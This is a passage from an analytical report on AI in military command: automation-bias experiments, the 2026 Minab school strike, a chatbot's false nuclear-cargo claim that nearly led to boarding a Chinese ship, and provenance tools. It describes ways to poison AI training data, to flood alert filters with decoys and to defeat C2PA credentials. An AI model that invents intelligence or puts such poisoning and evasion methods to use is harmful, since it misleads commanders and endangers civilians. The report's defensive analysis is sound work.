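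They exclude some signals, including the rate at which the display changes and the volume of alerts unrelated to cybersecurity, because an adversary might influence them. However, their description of the system's design lists "the alert volume itself" as an input. If the software inferred a high load from the number of alerts, a flood of decoys would make it hide more alerts, possibly including the real one. The rules also still use the number of tracked vessels, which an enemy can increase by sending more boats.

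Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make operators complacent. A technician who is used to software handling most alerts may approve the rest without thinking, especially when she is busy. They would therefore keep a record of every hidden alert for later audit and periodically require her to review a sample. Reviewing the sample would keep her in practice, but it would take some of the attention the system is supposed to save.

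### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Two well-known military accidents show why telling crews to trust their systems more, or less, is not enough. While fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output. In that paper's account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it.

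The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower version. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military code. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted their reading of the data. If so, the information was accurate and on time, and the error arose when the crew read it and reported it to the captain.

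During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One battery mistook a British Tornado for a radar-seeking missile and killed its crew of two. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error that went uncorrected because relying on automatic settings was established practice. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

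The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. These figures illustrate the base-rate problem, since friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one and even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to produce an error eventually.

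The operators might not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted the machine's data more, or the Tornado if they had trusted the machine's classification less. No enemy tampered with the system in either accident.

Reports that blame such accidents on AI need checking against the official inquiries. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) attributes the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 to AI-assisted analysis of movements. The US Air Force's review attributed it to execution errors, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. The crew of the *Vincennes* seems to have shown a similar bias.

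### Experiments on following advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow a machine's advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at ten aircraft, partly hidden from view, and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered a recommendation, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

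Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with some knowledge and experience of AI switched most often, at a predicted rate of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among those with the least and 16 per cent among those with the most. Other influences were smaller. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by about 2. These rates do not measure automation bias alone, because they also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

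Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. In their main comparison, the cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases and the comparison group in 11.6 per cent. (The rates in their descriptive statistics are 14 and 23 per cent, a similar ratio.) The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The comparison group's rate was nearly the same in both cases.

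Neither group treated AI advice significantly differently from human advice, so the test may have measured deference to advice in general.

Kahn and colleagues then looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer. The public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of 1,592 trials. Those trials seem to include some in which the AI was right. If so, the public followed more than 9 per cent of the wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets judged better than the public how far to trust the algorithm, and they cautiously suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason.

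A simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, which is close to chance. The groups also took the test about three years apart, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public. The cadets were all volunteers, and 45 per cent of those invited took part.

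The experiments may also understate the problem in a real headquarters. About half of the advice was wrong by design, whereas a system that a military keeps in service is presumably right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The participants also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, but an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box as soon as the image appears and so may never form an independent opinion.

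*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. That is far above the rates in the aircraft test, but it would be unwise to apply the figure to commanders without knowing which tasks and people were studied.

Evidence about serving officers is even more limited. Kahn and colleagues mention surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow in 2024 and by Lushenko in 2025, in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about its use and oversight. These surveys record opinions, which may differ from how the same people act on duty.

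If Lyell and Coiera's result also holds for military staffs, an adversary could exploit automation bias by leaving the system undisturbed for months, so that reviewers got used to correct recommendations, and then deceiving it only when deception mattered most. No known case supports this argument. Airport security partly addresses the same problem by inserting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, so that screeners keep finding something.

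### Advice that nobody can check

Each aircraft in the experiments was either friendly or hostile, and participants learned in practice rounds whether they had been right. Much of the output of newer systems can't be marked right or wrong so clearly. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, contrasts a model that labels a tank with one that proposes a plan or assesses an enemy's intentions. An operator can compare the label with the image. Nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work, and even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

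Pfaff concludes that neither an AI system's past reliability nor its users' experience is enough reason to trust its advice. Commanders who rely on their experience may accept a recommendation because it matches what they already think, which reinforces their biases. He proposes assessing the people and the software together, by asking whether the combination makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps the staff form plausible explanations and improves their decisions through feedback. His argument is theoretical, and the proposed measures would need testing.

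Pfaff's point applies more strongly to plans than to predictions. If a system often gives a 70 per cent chance that an enemy unit will move within a day, the staff can check over several hundred cases whether such units moved about 70 per cent of the time. They cannot check a plan for a particular battle this way, because the battle happens only once. Even with predictions, an adversary who knows about these checks could behave predictably while little is at stake and differently once the attack begins.

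Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are more concerned with how AI affects commanders over the years. They start from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that a good commander can quickly recognise what matters in a confused situation. This ability develops through practice, so officers who repeatedly defer to software may lose the judgement they need to overrule it. If they are right, the formal power to reject a recommendation would become less useful the longer a command used AI. Researchers could test this by comparing officers trained with and without such software on problems where it fails.

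To remedy this, they propose that commanders write down the reasoning behind their decisions, that other officers challenge it, and that headquarters keep methods that work without computers. A staff planning next week's operation has time to write down and debate its reasoning, but the harbour cell does not.

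## What do the failures of 2026 show?

The two best-documented failures of AI-supported command in 2026 were the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and the near-boarding of a Chinese merchant ship. Both appear to have been accidents, and no public evidence links an enemy to either. They matter to the study of attacks because in each case a false claim got through a headquarters that was working more or less as usual, and an enemy's false claim might get through at the same points. A November study of American strikes in Somalia adds figures on an early version of Maven.

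### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*. Counts of the dead differ. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the most detailed count, which Minab's prosecutor announced in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Drop Site News interviewed survivors and relatives and reached the same totals for children and teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Military Times and Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* give higher figures.

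| Source of the count | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor (DeCamp) | 156 | 120 |
| UN commission of inquiry (Berliner Zeitung) | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg (Berliner Zeitung) | No total given | 123 |
| UN and Iranian officials (Military Times) | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Iranian authorities (Fakti.bg) | 175 | 168 schoolgirls |

The figure 168 is the total death toll in one count and the number of schoolgirls killed in another, so both may come from a single figure that someone misread. The prosecutor's count is probably the most reliable because it came later and assigns each death to a category.

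As of early December, the Pentagon appears not to have published the findings of the investigation it opened in March. NPR has confirmed that a preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible. In mid-October, Bloomberg's sources said that the full investigation had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to the defense secretary planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* also includes the official reply that the investigation was ongoing and there were no updates to announce. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions that would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

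Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from officials, many of them anonymous, who spoke to Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and other outlets.

### An entry nobody corrected

The school had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times reports that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall appeared between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, and that a Reuters investigation found the school's website. Berliner Zeitung adds that a football pitch, play areas and markings where pupils lined up had been visible from above for years. The American military's main target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

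In 2019, one analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The note never reached commanders, and staff reviewed the building more than once without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so the lost note was probably not an isolated failure.

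The entry was out of date, although it had once been accurate and still had integrity, since nobody had tampered with it. Reviewers who saw only the label "IRGC facility" could not tell whether it was a month old or ten years old.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, at least two years after the wall went up and after an analyst had spotted the changes. If the figure is right, old pictures can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers may not have studied them closely, or may have mistaken a walled yard with a sports pitch for part of the base next door.

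### A thousand targets in a few days

The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation. Planners had only days to assess and approve the more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours. According to Berliner Zeitung, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from several hours to a few minutes.

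Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes a television interview in which Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, compared planning for this war with planning for the 2003 Iraq war. He said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan for about 1,000 targets in 2003, while this time one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a day off, each target received about five minutes, compared with more than 100 hours in 2003 on the same assumption. Sankar has a commercial interest in the comparison, and he was talking about planning as a whole, which involves much more than checking what a building is used for. But even if he exaggerated greatly, there would have been little time to question any one building.

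Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and officials told Bloomberg that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. But they all seem to have started from the same database entry, so their agreement added no more certainty than the copied posts did in the harbour example.

Two other safeguards might have helped. The New Indian Express reports that Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team looked at the site. The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for testing the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

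### Who was supposed to catch the error?

Some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or contradictory data, according to people involved in the investigation. Berliner Zeitung notes that nobody has explained why they expected Maven to do this. In a statement quoted by Outlook India, Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company adds that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

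Both accounts may be true. If so, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never promised, and nobody carried it out. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag possible reasons to reject it. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though it is not an admission of fault, since companies often add safeguards after an accident.

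Military Times reports that former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, pointing to the stale data people had fed into Maven. Lawfare similarly blames how the Pentagon selects targets, with or without AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

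The former officials seem to be right about where the error began, and no public account describes software deciding by itself to attack a school. Their case for leaving AI out of the explanation altogether is weaker. Maven helped make it possible to approve so many targets so quickly, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff trusted it with a check they would otherwise have had to do themselves.

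Of the three weaknesses discussed earlier, the problem with the data's origin and age has the strongest evidence, because several news organisations reported it separately. Time pressure probably contributed, but the error had survived for years before anyone was in a hurry, so a few more days might not have exposed it. The evidence for over-trust is weaker because it rests on anonymous officials' accounts of what their colleagues expected. The reviewers of the Minab site may also have seen no contrary evidence, unlike the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiments.

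Searching public sources for the site is the check most likely to have changed the outcome, since the school had a website. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. A team could also have done the searches by hand. If each search takes ten minutes, a list of 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours. Ten people could finish that in two 12-hour shifts, but the one remaining member of the civilian-harm team would have needed two weeks of such shifts.

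An enemy could exploit such a check by labeling a headquarters as a school on a public map that anyone can edit. A person should therefore review any mismatch, and software should not remove the target automatically.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led the American military to board a Chinese merchant ship in the Middle East during the war. CNN based the story on four anonymous sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (The Maritime Executive) relay CNN's account in enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of events.

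1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot drew on both open-source material and classified signals intelligence. It answered, wrongly, that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again, this time to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
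4. The report circulated, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft took off and armed teams prepared to board.
5. Officials took a closer look at the intelligence behind the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation.

The claim's origin disappeared when the analyst had AI format it as a report. Until then, at least the analyst knew that a chatbot had produced it. Afterwards it looked like any other intelligence report, and officials had to investigate to learn where it came from. Some information about its sources may have been lost even earlier, when the chatbot combined them. A chatbot can mix a line from a manifest, a phrase from an intercepted message and an invention in one fluent sentence, with nothing to distinguish them.

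The operation stopped because somebody went back to the sources, but the public accounts don't explain why that person did so. If a rule required the check before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer just happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky. There is some reason to suspect luck, because CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military, and its sources said that comparable errors had happened before.

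The claim that the false report "almost started a war" is the opinion of one anonymous source who spoke to CNN. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but governments have settled such disputes without fighting.

The evidence in this case supports lost origin most clearly, followed by over-trust, which took two forms. The analyst accepted a chatbot's answer without testing it, while the commanders trusted a familiar format and the analyst behind it. The commanders apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved, so they could not have shown automation bias towards it. Training officers to be more sceptical of AI would have helped the commanders only if somebody had also told them that the report came from AI.

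There is almost no evidence that the staff were under time pressure. The episode took place at the height of the war, but no deadline appears in the accounts. A cargo ship at 14 knots, an assumed but ordinary speed, needs about three days to cover 1,000 nautical miles, so the staff probably had hours for verification.

A second analyst might have prevented the episode by asking, before the report circulated, to see the manifest entry or intercept that identified the cargo as nuclear components. If the chatbot had made the claim up, the first analyst would have had nothing to show. A label such as "AI-assisted" would probably have helped less, because once most reports carry it, readers may ignore it much as operators ignore alarms that are usually false.

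### Maven's early years in Somalia

Minab and the ship are single events, so they cannot show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common. Shabibi (2026) tries to answer that question in *Maven's dawn*, using data from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

Airwars has recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, the military introduced Maven's image-recognition models there in December 2017, at the Baledogle air base. Shabibi compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and dividing them gives the last row of the table.

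| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 therefore come from the extra strikes and 19 from the higher toll per strike.

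The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about 6 percentage points, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but this increase might be partly due to chance. With so few strikes, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 5 points (its standard error).

A more serious problem is that other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. He also points out that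 the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it nearly impossible to isolate Maven's effect.

The study's more modest conclusion is that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they would look much the same if Maven had slightly reduced the harm from each strike and the looser rules had increased it by more. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same period and under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the records to do this.

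Accuracy figures make a large early benefit doubtful. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. She does not say that this applied in Somalia, where the models may have done better because developers first trained them on Somali drone footage. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 per cent. All these figures predate the models now in use.

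Maven sometimes detected what people had missed, though this did not always help. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, it detected a vehicle that American observers had overlooked, according to Shabibi, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who later told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the vehicle was wrongly judged to be a threat. The public record does not show who made that judgement or on what grounds.

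The Somali figures do not show how anyone chose a target, so they cannot support data origin, time pressure or over-trust as an explanation. Faster approval by more junior officers is, however, consistent with time pressure. Keeping the near-certainty rule, a check that the administration relaxed, would probably have prevented some deaths, whatever Maven contributed.

### From accident to attack

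For an attack on a command's data to succeed, the attacker has to get a false claim into the system, and the claim then has to survive until somebody acts on it. As probabilities,

*P*(success) = *P*(in) × *P*(through),

where *P*(through) is the probability that a false claim already in the system leads to action. At Minab and in the ship case, neglect and a chatbot supplied the false claim, so neither reveals anything about *P*(in). They show that *P*(through) is above zero for Minab, and that in the ship case it came close to producing an armed boarding.

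The failures of 2026 do not show how large *P*(through) is, because nobody has published how many false claims reviewers caught. Central Command's staff may have rejected 50 wrong targets in the same week and missed one, or they may have rejected none. The public evidence fits both cases, but an attacker would rate the chances very differently in each.

An attacker can choose a false claim that the victim already expects, which should make it more likely to pass review than an accidental error. But an outsider has to guess how the victim's reviews work, whereas an error that arises inside the organisation may already fit its habits.

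A check that stops an accident may fail against an attack. Officials in the ship case compared the report with its sources and found that the sources did not support it. If an enemy had forged the manifest, the same comparison would have confirmed the false claim. The public search proposed for Minab has the same weakness. It would probably expose an entry everybody had forgotten, but it could mislead a command if the enemy had prepared the websites in advance.

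The lack of known attacks also doesn't show that none has occurred, since a well-made attack would look like an accident. But suspicion needs evidence that an attack would explain better than an accident would, and the public accounts of Minab and the ship contain none. An ageing database that people update by hand is enough to explain the outdated entry, and chatbots invent things even when no one has tampered with them.

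Distinguishing the two would require records of which data and software contributed to each decision, and the American military may not always have them. In March 2026, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A military that can't tell whether AI contributed to a strike is unlikely to find out whether an enemy had tampered with the AI.

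## What can provenance tracking prove?

A military that wants to know which data and software contributed to a decision has to record them at the time. Provenance tracking does this by signing data where a sensor or a person creates them and logging every later change. A signature can show that an image has not changed since a particular camera signed it, and the log can show which recommendations depended on that image. Neither can show that a truck in the image was a real launcher.

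### One image, from camera to headquarters

Suppose the drone in the first example photographs the truck at 09:00. The image is about 5 million bytes, and software on the drone attaches the time and the truck's position.

The software then computes a hash, a short string that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The headquarters can recompute the hash when the image arrives and compare it with the original hash. But if the hash travels with the image, an intruder on the relay can replace both.

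A digital signature prevents this. The drone holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to turn the hash into a signature that anyone can check with a matching public key. An intruder who alters the image cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key. The headquarters also needs a certificate from an authority it trusts, confirming that the public key belongs to that drone. If someone steals the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. The signature must cover the time and position as well as the pixels, or the intruder could still change the coordinates.

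A valid signature does not show that the drone was running its proper software. Device attestation is a way to check this. As the drone starts up, a security chip takes the hash *h* of each program before it runs and combines it with a running value *r*:

*r*(new) = *H*(*r*(old) ‖ *h*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious program cannot erase the trace of its own start. The headquarters sends the drone a random number, and the chip signs that number together with *r*, using a key that the manufacturer installed. The headquarters then compares *r* with the value for approved software. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. However, an attack on a program that is already running may leave *r* unchanged.

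A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority. The drone sends the authority the image's hash, and the authority adds the time from its own clock and signs both. This proves that the image existed by then, but not that it was new, because anyone could submit last month's picture today. To establish the earliest time the picture could have been taken, the headquarters could send a random number at 08:59 for the camera to sign along with the image. If the camera's software is sound, the camera took the picture between 08:59 and the time on the stamp. This would also reveal whether a spoofer had changed the drone's clock to a time outside that range.

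Later stages legitimately compress the image, crop it or draw a box on it. Each change alters the hash, so the first signature no longer matches. The software therefore has to keep the original, store each version as a new file and record which file it came from.

### A graph of sources and products

A recommendation that reaches an officer rests on several files, and valid signatures do not show which file supports which conclusion. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out a standard vocabulary for recording this, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted. Its three basic types are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. Links between them record, for example, that a fusion process *used* an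 image, that a track *was derived from* that image, and that a program *acted on behalf of* a unit.

For the truck, the record might look like this:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming | None | Image | Drone, for its squadron |
| Fusion | Image, radar return, intercepted signal | Track of one truck | Fusion software |
| Classification | Image | Label: probable launcher | Vision model |
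| Ranking | Track, label, list of weapons | Recommendation to strike | Ranking software, for the targeting cell |
| Review | Recommendation, image | Review note | A named analyst |

If the staff learn that the intercepted signal came from a decoy transmitter, a program can follow the links forwards from the signal and mark the track, the recommendation and the review note. It does not mark the label, which came only from the image. Somebody should then re-examine each marked product, which may still be right if the image and the radar return support it.

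W3C's standard supplies the links but no recall procedure, so a headquarters would have to write its own rule for passing a mark from a source to its products. The hard part is deciding which links to follow. Moreau and Missier point out that using one thing while making another does not prove derivation, since a painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas. Likewise, a language model that receives 40 documents may base its summary on five. Following only the documents that the summary cites may miss a false one that influenced the text, but following all 40 marks far too many products. In an invented example, one document reaches four summaries, each summary feeds five reports, and each report feeds five briefings, so the rule marks 4 + 20 + 100 = 124 products. A staff that receives 124 warnings about one document may start ignoring them. It would help to put the products that somebody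 is about to act on at the top of the list.

Missing links cause the opposite problem. If each step records its links 95 per cent of the time, and the omissions are unrelated, the chance that a five-step chain is complete is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. When someone copies a claim onto a slide or reads it out over the radio, the graph no longer tracks it. In the case of the Chinese ship, the missing link would have been between the chatbot's answer and the formatted report.

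An attacker with access could also abuse recall by declaring a genuine radar report false, which would withdraw every warning that relied on it. Withdrawal notices therefore need their own signatures and provenance records. The standard allows for this with "bundles", which record the provenance of provenance records.

Moreau and Missier also define invalidation, the point at which an entity can no longer be used, for example because it has expired. A target database could use this to give every entry a date after which someone must confirm it again. At Minab, such a rule would have flagged the old entry, though staff had already reviewed the building without correcting the entry.

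### What the main tools cover

| Tool | What it describes | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA credentials | A media file | Which key signed it, and the edits that the signer declared | Whether the scene was genuine |
| AI inventory | A system's models, datasets and software | Which versions the system contains and where the supplier got them | Whether the training data contain poison |
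| NATO metadata label | A file or message that allies share | How secret it is and who may receive it | Whether it is accurate |
| Source rating | A source and one of its reports | An analyst's judgement of both | Whether the judgement is right |

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft among its members. Its credentials are signed metadata that travel with a picture or video. Device attestation has its own specification, according to *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024).

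*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines the specifications of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and the programs that check credentials. One of the researchers works for the US National Security Agency. They found that the underlying cryptography was sound but that the coalition combined its parts badly.

Some of the flaws would matter greatly to a command. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores a picture's location in a part of the file that the signature does not protect, so that users can remove the location for privacy. The researchers changed the location, and a checking program displayed the false one without a warning. They could also replace a trusted timestamp undetected, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An attacker might replace the timestamp to make an old picture of a launcher look recent.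 A military could avoid both problems by signing the whole file and including the time in the signed data.

The checking programs sometimes gave conflicting results. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (September 2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture by putting it into Nikon's own file format and exploiting a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates, but the checking programs did not check for revocation by default. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one program still accepted the picture's signature and another rejected it, and neither reported the revocation. Attestation would probably not have helped, since the flaw was in Nikon's official software.

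In a field trial by Arizona's Secretary of State, a signed picture that passed the check in January 2025 failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates partly explain such failures. C2PA had written of version 2.0 that credentials could be validated indefinitely, even after certificates expired.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses. They applied a stricter standard than the coalition's by adding three security goals to the two that C2PA claims, but they found that C2PA also failed to meet its own two. Their study is a preprint. They note that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

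AI inventories cover the system that processes the picture, which C2PA does not. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 fields for these inventories, with CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, among the publishers. The fields include the inventory author's signature, a hash of each model and dataset, any earlier model or dataset it derives from, where the data came from, and how people labelled them. If a labelling contractor turned out to be dishonest, a command with good inventories could quickly find every system that used the contractor's work.

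An inventory is only as detailed as the supplier makes it. For a commercial language model, the entry under data origin might read "web crawling", which would not reveal 250 poisoned documents. If whoever compiles the inventory cannot access the model file, the group says to enter its hash as unknown. Such lack of access may be common when a military rents a model over a network. The group also considered a field for how much a system may decide by itself, but left it out, partly because countries may handle this differently. It concedes that an inventory alone is not enough and has to feed other security tools. For ordinary software, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updates a list from 2021.

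NATO's labels have a narrower purpose, which is to control the release of information. The STANAG 4774 standard defines a common format for confidentiality labels, and STANAG 4778 defines ways to bind a label to its data, with a signature if necessary. Software at the boundary between two countries' networks can then release or withhold a report based on its label. The binding makes it harder to attach a "releasable" label to the wrong file, but it does not show whether the report is accurate.

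Intelligence analysts have long rated a report's credibility separately from its source's reliability. NATO's system rates the source from A to F and the report from 1 to 6, where F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. A drone camera with an excellent record might get an A while one of its pictures gets only a 5 (improbable) because the supposed launcher casts the wrong shadow. A report needs confirmation from independent sources to get a 1, the top grade, but an analyst can mistake two copies of the same post for independent confirmation. A provenance graph could catch that mistake. It does not show whether a source tells the truth, however, so analysts would still need the ratings.

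### The joint guidance of 2025 and 2026

The main official guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems is *AI Data Security*, which NSA issued in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends hashing data in storage and in transit, signing each original dataset, and having whoever changes a dataset sign the new version. It also recommends recording every change in a ledger that users can add to but not rewrite. If the database fails its certificate check before training, the developer should stop and audit it.

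The guidance describes one attack that a hash can detect and one that it can't. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy addresses whose owners have let them expire, then replace the pictures. Buying enough addresses to poison a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost as little as $60. If the curator recorded a hash of each original picture, anyone who downloads the collection can detect the replacement. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before it publishes one of its regular snapshots, and industry researchers estimated that this could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. A hash wouldn't detect these edits, because the curator would compute it from the poisoned page. NSA and its partners suggest delaying publication until someone has reviewed recent edits, or capturing pages in random order.

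Some of their other advice is weaker. They suggest trusting a picture and caption from the web only if the pair appears on many sites, which a network like Pravda could arrange. They would ask suppliers to certify that models are free of "known" compromised data, but a supplier that had never noticed a backdoor could honestly sign. They also suggest that abrupt changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to ordinary changes in the data, but a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger may cause neither.

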